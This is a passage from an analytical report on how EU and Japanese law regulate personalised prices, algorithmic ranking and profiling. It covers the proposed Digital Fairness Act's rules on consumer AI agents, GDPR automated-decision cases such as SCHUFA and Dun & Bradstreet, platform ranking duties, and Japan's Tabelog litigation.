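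Nationality and residence have their own rules, which exist to keep the EU a single market. Since December 2018 the Geo-blocking Regulation has barred traders from blocking people in other member states from a website, or redirecting them to a local version without their consent. It also entitles customers to buy on the same terms as locals in three situations:

- goods that the trader delivers to an address in a country it already serves, or lets customers collect there;
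- online services such as cloud storage, though not copyrighted works such as music and e-books;
- services the customer receives on the spot, such as a hotel stay or a concert.

The regulation allows a shop to charge €50 on its German site and €60 on its French one, but a French customer who is willing to collect the goods in Germany must get the €50 price. The regulation does not cover transport or financial services, though separate rules forbid airlines to discriminate by a passenger's nationality or place of residence. It helps only customers who find the foreign site, and it does not stop a firm from charging two residents of the same town different prices.

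### What the Commission has proposed

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the 2005 directive and move its general test, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist into a regulation. EU regulations apply directly, but member states have to write directives into national law, and the Commission complains that the current rules exist in 27 different versions. It also argues that the old framework predates "the data and attention economy", including personalisation. Its 2024 review of consumer law concluded that the existing directives were still needed but left gaps and legal uncertainty.

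Enforcement may be the bigger motive. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly, and that it wants to pursue the largest cross-border cases itself. A parallel revision of the rules on cooperation between consumer authorities would give the Commission investigative powers. Article 35(6) of the act would let it fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cases, national authorities would keep their present maximum fine, which must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

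Several provisions concern price and service in general. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), sellers of tickets with dynamic prices would have to show people in a virtual queue the current and highest possible prices. The same report mentions guaranteed access to human customer service, which could help Ben when the payment page fails and he gets only a chatbot. Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. Putting expensive hotels first for people judged well off might count as such a design, though legislators wrote that wording with deceptive buttons and countdown clocks in mind.

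Any breach of the new digital chapter would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not also have to prove that the breach distorted a consumer's decision. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, so firms would have until 2028 to comply even if Parliament and Council agreed in 2027.

### Minors and vulnerable consumers

Article 13 is the only part of the proposal that would forbid personalised prices as such. It would apply only if the firm personalises the price through profiling, does so in a way that is "reasonably likely to cause harm", and knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out whether a consumer is in either group.

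The harm condition is sensible, since it presumably spares student discounts and cheaper plans for teenagers. The knowledge condition is more of a problem. A game company whose account records show that a player is 14 could not use the player's spending habits to raise the price of an extra life, but a shop that never asks for ages probably could, which gives it a reason not to start asking. Much also depends on what counts as knowing. If a firm's model labels customers as "in financial distress", the firm will find it hard to deny that it knew. If the model only learns that certain patterns of late-night browsing go with a willingness to pay more, the firm can reasonably say that nobody there knew who was vulnerable. As the blog notes, the "reasonable certainty" threshold and the absence of any duty to process extra data make the ban narrower than the headlines suggest.

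Article 12 covers advertising and lacks the harm condition. It would forbid traders from using profiling to target advertisements at a consumer they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. It would also forbid targeting consumers of any age using sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. Online platforms already face similar limits, and the article would extend them to other traders. There is no matching ban on using sensitive data to set prices, which leaves that question to data protection law.

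Who counts as vulnerable is disputed. The new Article 5(3) would replace the old list of infirmity, age and credulity with disability, age, credulity or a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, is much less satisfied. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* argues that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses from behaviour.

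Both readings are partly right, because the new wording covers more kinds of vulnerability than the old but sets a high threshold for those it adds. Someone who has just lost a parent would probably meet that threshold, but someone who is tired and short of money at the end of the month might not. Pricing algorithms would be applied far more often to people in the second situation. Article 13 seems likely to use the Article 5(3) meaning of "vulnerable", and if it does, the ban on harmful prices has the same limit.

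The Commission had considered going further. In its 2025 consultation, it looked at introducing rules on firms targeting consumers' vulnerabilities with personalised advertising and pricing (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which Article 12 leaves out. Dachwitz (2026) argues in *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the act is a patchwork leaving people unprotected against online tracking and the data trade. This criticism is fair for personalised pricing, since banning some uses of a profile does little to limit the collection of the data behind it.

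More broadly, Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves. Companies would mostly have to let users turn off addictive features such as autoplay. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in. Similarly, ordinary adults shown personal prices would still get a notice and have to decide what to do about it.

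Consumer groups are generally more positive. The day before publication, *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (BEUC, 2026) backed the plan, and BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, called for clear red lines where websites exploit vulnerabilities. The Commission estimates that its measures could spare consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, but that figure includes the value of lost time and covers the whole package, not just the pricing rules.

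Before the proposal existed, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, objected that the need for rules on "dark patterns", the usual name for manipulative design, was hard to judge because nobody had clearly defined the term. The proposal partly answers this by listing ten banned designs, but the same objection applies to "harm" in Article 13. Other critics say that authorities should enforce the existing law better instead. The German government's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV) replied in *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that enforcement can only be as good as the rules behind it. The council has the better argument on personalised prices, because the present fairness test leaves it unclear when a secret personal price is unlawful.

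### Agents that buy for consumers

Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes contracts for people. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing human intervention. The recitals include AI systems that work under human oversight, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that the definition is independent of the one in the EU's AI Act. It may therefore include simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules, and it still covers a tool if the user approves every purchase.

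Article 26 applies to any trader that offers consumers such a system. That means an independent agent that buys from many shops, and also a retailer's own assistant. Financial services are outside it. The trader must provide clear and accessible controls, and on first use the consumer has to make an active choice between three levels of autonomy:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only certain contracts, according to criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price;
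- confirm nothing, so that the agent concludes contracts by itself.

The trader must record the choice on a durable medium, such as an email, and the consumer can change it at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give the main facts, including the price and the seller's identity. According to the recitals, consumers keep their rights even when the agent is fully autonomous, so a user can still return a coat that the agent bought by mistake.

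Suppose Ana lets her agent book rooms by itself up to €150. It can then book a €140 room without asking her. But if the hotel pays the agent's provider a commission on each booking, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to tell Ana about the payment and wait for her confirmation, even though the price is within her limit. The same applies if the provider has any other conflict of interest with the seller, and no autonomy setting overrides this requirement.

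Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work on AI agents the Commission cites in its impact assessment, calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal, according to Dolejš. The disclosure duty is meant to keep agents from becoming "double agents" that work for the user and the seller at once. The William Fry lawyers describe it as a duty of loyalty in the form of a product specification. They point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within its mandate, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask the user each time a paying seller was involved. This would give firms a reason to charge users instead of sellers, so people might have to pay for the more independent agents.

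The rule has some weak points. If most sellers pay commissions, Ana will see a disclosure with almost every purchase and may end up approving purchases as automatically as people accept cookies. Disclosure is required when the agent proposes a contract, so Ana learns about the conflict of interest for the hotel it suggests, but not about the cheaper hotel it left out because that one pays no commission. It is also unclear how the duty would apply to a retailer's own assistant, since the retailer has an interest in every sale the assistant suggests. If each suggestion counts as a conflict, the assistant could never buy anything without asking the customer.

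On its face, the conflict rule also does not cover a provider's efforts to cut its own costs. Ben's agent may check five hotels instead of fifty because its provider wants to save money on computing, even though no seller is paying anyone. Ben could then rely only on the general fairness test, and he would have the same difficulty proving that he got a worse service than Ana.

Article 27 covers deals in which both sides use automated systems, such as when Ana's agent deals with the hotel's booking agent. It would relax the information duties in these deals, which makes sense when nobody is reading a web page. Ana's knowledge of the deal would then depend largely on what her agent passes on. If the relaxed duties include the notice that a price is personalised, the hotel could set a price from Ana's data and her agent could accept it, and she would have no reason to look for a better one.

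## European data and platform law on profiling and ranking

EU data protection law applies as soon as a firm collects or uses information about an identifiable person, which is earlier than EU consumer law, which applies once the firm deals with a buyer. Data protection law therefore also covers the profile an algorithm uses to set a price or produce a list. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a right in itself, so a firm that sorts people by prediction needs a legal justification even if nobody loses money. For the most consequential predictions, the firm usually also needs a human who can overrule the system.

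EU law lets a platform rank offers in almost any order, but the platform must explain the order to its users and to the sellers it lists. The largest platforms must also offer a ranking that does not use the user's profile, and some of them must not favour their own products.

### When an algorithm may decide alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost any firm that processes the data of people in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that have legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affect them. The Court of Justice reads this as a ban in principle, so a firm can break the rule even if nobody has objected.

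The ban applies only if there is a decision, a machine made it alone, and its effect is serious enough. Suppose the booking site's software predicts that Ben will commit payment fraud and closes his account. This is clearly a decision, but whether the software made it alone depends on what the staff did. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who approves whatever the system recommends therefore doesn't count. For prices and service, the seriousness of the effect is the hardest condition to apply.

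A decision that meets all three conditions is lawful only under one of three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A firm relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Firms may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Under the preamble, such decisions should not concern children. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

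The contract exception is narrow. A site that handles millions of bookings can argue that it must screen for fraud automatically, but it would struggle to argue that it must set Ben's price from his browsing history, since it could charge everyone the same price for the room.

### When a score is already a decision

Often one firm makes the prediction and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

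The Court of Justice of the EU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that SCHUFA's credit score was a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

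The judgment did not declare credit scoring illegal. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for lawful automated decisions. The German court doubted that the national statute on scoring qualified as an exception, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The statute does prohibit firms from deciding on a contract using a score calculated only from a person's address, which helps limit unequal treatment by neighbourhood.

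The reasoning should extend beyond credit. If a data company sells shops a score for how likely each visitor is to compare prices, and the shops follow it almost mechanically, the data company cannot avoid Article 22 by arguing that its clients make the decisions. The case is harder if a shop combines the score with many other signals. In both cases, Article 22 applies only if the effect on the shopper is significant.

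### The right to an explanation

A person facing an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In an Austrian case that tested this right, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

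The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not use either to contest the result. The Court suggested that a firm might instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the outcome. For example, the site could tell Ben that it would have accepted his booking if he had not cancelled three others this year.

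Firms can still protect trade secrets, but claiming one is not enough to withhold information. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the firm must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides in closed proceedings how much the person may see. The Court did not accept an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

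This right is far stronger than the right to a one-line notice that a price is personalised. But a firm's duty to give this explanation is certain only for decisions that Article 22 covers, so how much Ben can learn also depends on how strongly the decision affects him.

### Is a higher price a significant effect?

The first argument against applying the rule to Ben's price is the rule's wording, which requires an effect *similarly* significant to a legal one. The preamble's examples are the refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Paying €155 instead of €140 for a room is not like being refused a loan or a job, and Ben can try another site. The criteria in the 2018 guidelines are whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a lasting impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Their pricing example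 is a charge so high that it effectively bars someone from the goods or service.

There are several arguments for applying Article 22 to personalised prices. A price is a term of a contract, so setting it arguably has a legal effect, whatever its size. Small surcharges also add up if the same profile follows a person from one purchase to the next. CK's case involved only €10 a month, but it is weaker support than it seems, because the company had refused CK a contract altogether and the Court took it as given that Article 22 applied.

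In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's systems for allocating rides and setting fares in advance affected drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22. But drivers depend on those fares for their income, whereas Ben only books a hotel occasionally.

EU legislators left open whether personalised prices fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. When they introduced the notice on personalised prices in 2019, they stated in the preamble that it did not affect the right to be free of automated decisions. They evidently thought that some personalised prices were lawful and that others might come under Article 22. The most defensible reading is that the article does not cover ordinary retail price differences but does cover refusals and prices that amount to refusals. It probably also covers steep surcharges on necessities such as electricity, a phone line or insurance.

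Service quality follows the same pattern. Getting a chatbot instead of a person, or a search of five hotels instead of fifty, is irritating, but few judges would call it significant. The effect becomes significant if the lower tier stops someone from cancelling a contract, claiming a refund or reaching the service at all. A tier the user chooses raises little difficulty, because the provider does not evaluate the person.

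The rest of the GDPR applies even where Article 22 does not. The site needs a legal basis for profiling Ben. If it relies on its "legitimate interests", Ben can object, and the site must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds. If the profiling is for direct marketing, such as personalised vouchers sent by email, the site must stop when he objects, whatever its grounds. In principle, Europeans can therefore opt out of inferred prices and tiers, but only if they know about the profiling.

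### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The part on AI is now law, but the part on data, which would amend the GDPR, is not.

The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions, and *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, made the same complaint. The member states also resisted. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the ban and its three exceptions. It moved into the preamble the Commission's main idea, that a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

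A leaked June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added that a firm choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. Critics of regulation also objected. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that the Council was cutting the statute while expanding the preamble, which would leave more power with the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform.

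The change would help lenders and fraud departments most. A bank could no longer lose its case merely because a clerk might have assessed the application instead. The change would help companies that personalise prices less, because the decision itself would still have to be necessary for the contract, and a hotel can sell a room without tailoring the price to the guest.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's netzpolitik.org report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) lists Germany, Austria and Estonia as voting against it. Rudl expects the European Parliament's position in February. Talks between the institutions can begin only after Parliament has adopted its position, White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the institutions agree,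 the 2018 text of Article 22 remains in force.

### Explaining the order of a list

The EU's ranking rules come from several overlapping laws. Some protect consumers, some protect business users, and the strictest apply only to the biggest platforms.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | State the main parameters of their recommendations and any way to change them |
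| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once designated | Offer a version of each recommender system that uses no profiling |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a | Online marketplaces | Tell shoppers the main parameters behind search results and their relative importance |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, blacklist | Traders that let consumers search for products | Label advertisements and paid placement in the results |
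| Platform-to-business regulation, Articles 5 and 7 | Platforms that connect sellers with consumers; search engines | Tell business users how ranking works and how the platform treats its own offers |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Designated gatekeepers | Not rank their own products above similar ones from others |

The Digital Services Act's definition of a recommender system covers the order of search results as well as social media feeds. Under Article 27, a platform must name the most important criteria and explain why they matter. A booking site might list price, distance, review scores, commission and the user's earlier bookings. Ben would learn from this that his history counts, but not that it pushed the cheap hotels down his page. Article 27 requires only a general description of the system, and no provision in the table entitles a user to an explanation of a particular list.

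Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms on the Commission's list of very large platforms, including Booking.com, to let users choose recommendations that aren't based on profiling. Two people who choose this option on Booking.com and search for hotels with the same terms should see much the same order. The site could still show them different prices, since the article governs only recommendations.

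A platform can also make the option of a non-profiled feed so inconvenient that few people use it. Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. In October 2025, in urgent proceedings brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to keep the feed users had chosen.

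Hidden paid ranking is on the blacklist of practices that are always unfair. Payment can be indirect, so if a hotel agrees to a higher commission in return for a higher place, the site must label the result. An ordinary listing or membership fee does not count as payment for ranking unless its purpose is to buy a higher place. The rule bans only undisclosed paid ranking, so a site may sell every place on its first page if it labels them all.

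### What platforms owe to sellers

A hotel that drops from first place to ninth in a platform's ranking can rely on the EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019. The platform's terms must set out the main ranking parameters, the reasons for their relative importance and any way to pay for a better position. They must also describe any advantage the platform gives its own products. The platform does not have to reveal its algorithm or details that would help sellers manipulate the results.

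A platform must give a hotel individual reasons only in some situations. It must state why if it restricts or suspends the hotel's listing, and it must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the relationship. The Digital Services Act also requires reasons when a platform demotes content for being illegal or against its terms. Sellers complain most about drops in ranking caused by model updates, such as one that gives more weight to recent reviews, and they can do least about them. In that case the hotel can only read the platform's general description of how it ranks listings.

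The Commission proposed to repeal this regulation through the Digital Omnibus, arguing that newer platform laws had made much of it redundant. Only a few provisions, mainly on suspensions and complaints, would have stayed in force until the end of 2032. But the newer laws do not fully replace the regulation's duties towards sellers, and several governments objected. The April compromise from the Council of the EU would keep the articles on ranking and on platforms' own products indefinitely. It would repeal others at once, including the one that lets trade associations sue on their members' behalf. A hotel would keep its right to the information but would more often have to enforce it alone. These changes depend on the same unfinished negotiations, so the whole regulation still applies.

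### Platforms that rank their own products

The Digital Markets Act goes beyond disclosure for the most powerful platforms. It allows the Commission to designate firms as gatekeepers, meaning companies that many businesses depend on to reach consumers. Gatekeepers include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from others, and requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

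The ban in Article 6(5) grew out of the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently while its algorithms demoted rivals. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. Under Article 6(5), the Commission no longer has to prove dominance or harm to competition in each case.

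The act's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants and applies even if the user sees only one result. A voice assistant that always suggests its gatekeeper's own music service is therefore ranking. The ban on gatekeepers favouring their own services protects rival sellers, not users who get worse results than others. A gatekeeper that shows Ana and Ben different hotels, none of them its own, does not obviously favour itself. To object, Ben would have to argue that the ranking conditions are unfair, and legislators wrote the fairness requirement with businesses in mind.

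The Digital Markets Act also covers cases where users choose between versions of a service. Gatekeepers need users' consent to combine personal data across their services, and must offer users who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had let users choose only between consenting to have their data combined and paying for a version without advertisements.

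### Social scores and exploited weaknesses

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for violations. Two of the bans, in force since February 2025, can affect commercial profiling.

The ban on social scoring covers private firms as well as governments. It applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The resulting score must also lead to worse treatment that is either unrelated to the context the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. A site that uses Ben's past hotel bookings to set his hotel price stays within one context, and a €15 surcharge is probably not disproportionate. If the site bought data on his dating life or political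 posts and charged him more because of them, it would be much closer to breaking the ban.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions use similar distinctions. Under the guidelines, an insurer may not obtain a customer's unrelated spending data from a bank and use it to raise the price of their life insurance. They allow a shop to give faster refunds to customers who buy often and return little, because the benefit matches the behaviour and everyone else keeps the standard process. A commercial score is therefore safest when the firm uses data from its own dealings with the customer for a related purpose and the consequences are modest.

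The other ban concerns AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would cover advertising ruinous loans to people whom a model has identified as desperate for money, but not charging a tired traveller a little more, because tiredness is not on the list and the harm is small. The ban on personal prices in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would not require the harm to be significant.

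### High-risk systems and the postponed duties

Besides its prohibitions, the AI Act lists high-risk uses that are lawful under strict conditions. These include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits, recruiting staff and allocating work according to workers' behaviour. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Banks and insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the systems. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a human had the final say. This would fill a gap in the GDPR, whose equivalent right is certain only for fully automated decisions.

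Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May after failing to agree in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved it in June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it is probably delayed too.

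Someone in OQ's position therefore has to rely on the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment for at least another year. The delay does not affect Ben, because software that sets hotel prices, ranks hotels or assigns customers to a chatbot is not on the high-risk list.

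## Japan's duties on large platforms

Japan has no general ban on treating consumers differently, and unlike in the EU, sellers do not have to disclose that a price is personalised. A booking site may show Ana a room at ¥20,000 and Ben the same room at ¥22,000 without telling either of them, as long as it does not mislead them about the price. Japan regulates more closely how platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. A few very large platforms must explain their rankings and report to the government every year, and competition law forbids a firm to exploit a business that depends on it.

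Japan's platform act of 2020 was designed to have platforms improve by their own efforts and to keep state involvement to the minimum necessary, according to *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (2025), an overview from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI calls this "co-regulation": the state sets the framework and platforms fill in the details. Article 1 of the act refers to the need to protect the interests of sellers on platforms, but does not mention shoppers' interests in the same way.

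### What the largest platforms must explain

The act has been in force since February 2021 and applies only to platforms that METI designates, in categories the government chooses. An online shopping mall, for example, qualifies if its annual sales in Japan are at least ¥300 billion (about $2 billion). The first five companies designated were Amazon, Rakuten, Yahoo, Apple and Google, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Designation of Amazon, Rakuten, Yahoo, Apple and Google*. In October 2022 METI designated Google, Meta and Yahoo for digital advertising, and its list now includes TikTok's advertising business. The categories do not include hotel-booking or restaurant-review sites, so the act does not cover the site that Ana and Ben use.

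A designated mall must tell both sellers and shoppers the main factors behind its rankings, as the NLI Research Institute (2022) explains. It must also disclose whether advertising payments affect the order. As in the EU, shoppers get only this general description, not an explanation of a particular page of results. The mall must tell shoppers what data it collects on their searches and purchases, and how it uses that data.

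A platform must also tell sellers its grounds for refusing to deal with them and how they can complain. It must normally give them 15 days' notice before changing its terms and 30 days' notice before ending the relationship. Sellers can take problems to METI, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

Each designated platform reports to METI every year on its disclosures, its complaints and the steps it has taken to deal fairly with sellers. METI consults experts, sellers and others, then publishes an evaluation, which the platform must try to act on. The first evaluation, in December 2022, covered online shopping malls and app stores. It raised the issues of how they explained suspensions to sellers and how they treated their own affiliated businesses. METI's February 2024 report examined Amazon, Google, Apple, Yahoo, Meta and Rakuten, and also evaluated digital advertising, according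 to Digital Policy Alert.

If a platform fails to make a required disclosure, METI can recommend that it do so and then order it to, but the maximum fine for defying the order is only ¥1 million (less than $10,000). The reviews get some force from publicity and from METI's power to refer a case to the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the competition authority, which has stronger powers.

### Abuse of a superior bargaining position

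The JFTC enforces the Antimonopoly Act, which has two rules on unequal treatment of businesses. One forbids a firm from unjustly favoring or disfavoring another business in the terms or execution of a transaction. The other forbids a firm from using a superior bargaining position to unjustly disadvantage a trading partner.

A firm has a superior bargaining position if it is stronger than the business it is dealing with, according to the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu. It does not have to dominate a market, as it would under the equivalent EU rule. Courts and the JFTC ask whether losing the relationship would damage the weaker firm so badly that it has to accept even very unfavourable demands. They consider how much of its trade depends on the stronger firm, that firm's standing in the market and how easily the weaker firm could switch.

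This rule covers many more firms than the platform act, including platforms that METI has never designated. Its application is also harder to predict, because the same platform can hold a superior position over one restaurant and not over another. The law firm Jones Day (2022) reports criticism that the concept is vague and intrusive.

The JFTC has also applied these rules to how prominently a platform displays sellers' offers. In November 2024 it inspected Amazon Japan on suspicion of pressing sellers to cut prices in return for a better chance of appearing in the "buy box", the panel through which most customers order.

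### The Tabelog case

The fullest judicial test of these rules concerned Tabelog, Japan's most widely used site for restaurant reviews. Tabelog listed about 900,000 restaurants in May 2019, whether or not their owners agreed, according to the seminar paper *判例ゼミ第1回 食べログ事件* (阿久津 and 重村, 2023). It scores each restaurant out of five, giving more weight to some reviewers, mainly those with more experience of eating out. Restaurants can pay for a membership that moves them up the default search results but does not change their score.

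On 21 May 2019 Kakaku.com, which runs Tabelog, changed the algorithm, which lowered the scores of chains. It counted a restaurant as part of a chain if the same operator ran at least two outlets under one name, but exempted fast-food and family restaurants. Kakaku.com did not tell the restaurants affected. Hanryumura, which runs the Korean barbecue chain KollaBo, saw the scores of 21 outlets fall by an average of 0.2 points. It sued for about ¥639 million ($4.3 million) and an order to stop Tabelog using the new rule. It said it had lost more than 5,000 customers a month, according to the news service Nordot.

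The chain's dependence on Tabelog was central to the case. The chain said that customers who came through the site brought in 31% of its sales on average. It said these sales fell from about ¥458 million in the nine months to February 2019 to ¥216 million in the nine months to February 2020, before the pandemic had much effect in Japan.

The Tokyo District Court asked the JFTC for its opinion, which is unusual in a private lawsuit. The JFTC replied in September 2021 that the scores could count as part of a transaction with a restaurant, according to a timeline from the same seminar series. Kakaku.com had argued that it published the scores for diners and that they were unrelated to its paid service to restaurants. If the court had accepted this argument, neither rule on unequal treatment could have applied.

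In June 2022 the court found that Kakaku.com had abused a superior bargaining position, and awarded the chain ¥38.4 million (about $286,000). The award covered two years of the outlets' losses, which the court estimated at ¥1.6 million a month, according to Jiji Press' *食べログ評価下げ「優越地位乱用」 独禁法違反、3840万円賠償命令* (2022). The court refused to ban the algorithm, partly because diners consider more than scores. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the court also thought the harm might fade as consumers took the change into account. MLex's *Japan court decision on ranking algorithm pushes digital-platform ball forward* described the ruling as putting the court ahead of the competition regulator.

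Both sides appealed, and in January 2024 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. In its judgment, published on the Japanese courts' website (裁判所), the court still agreed with the chain on most points. It found that the score affected a restaurant's dealings with Tabelog, because members pay for visibility partly in the hope of gaining more reviews and a better score. It also found that chains had received worse treatment than the independent restaurants they compete with, and that Kakaku.com held a superior position and used it when it changed the scores on its own authority.

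The chain lost because the High Court did not find the treatment unjust. On appeal, Kakaku.com disclosed that it had introduced a new scoring method on the same day as the correction for chains. It said that the correction offset a side effect of this method, and that another change reduced the influence of fake reviews. Hanryumura said Kakaku.com had invented this account for the appeal. The court believed Kakaku.com and judged the three changes together. It accepted that they were meant to bring scores closer to ordinary diners' opinions and were a reasonable way to do so.

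The High Court also found too little evidence of harm to competition. Hanryumura had shown that it had lost customers, but not how it fared against nearby independent restaurants of the same kind. The judges added that the chains' old scores may have been too high because chains collect so many reviews. They rejected the argument that Tabelog should have warned restaurants about the change, because those that knew the details in advance could have worked around it. Tabelog had announced that it revised the algorithm regularly, so restaurants could expect their scores to change.

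The Supreme Court has since unanimously dismissed the chain's appeal, according to Particle.news' *Japan’s Top Court Rejects Appeal in Tabelog Ratings Dispute, Confirming Platform’s Win*. Platforms may therefore treat groups of sellers differently if they have a sensible reason related to the service they offer consumers. The High Court said a restaurant might win if a platform lowered its score to help a competitor, or if the score fell sharply because of a change that was not necessary and reasonable for its stated purpose.

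The court's reasoning on advance notice is sound, because a score that restaurants can game is no use to diners. Its reasoning on proof is less convincing, because a restaurant normally can't see its rivals' bookings and so will struggle to make the comparison the court wanted. A customer in China has a similar difficulty proving that a neighbour paid a lower delivery fee. The published judgment also redacts most of what the new scoring method did and why chains needed a correction. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a smaller correction would have been enough, or why the correction applied to a barbecue chain but not to a hamburger chain.

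### App stores and search on smartphones

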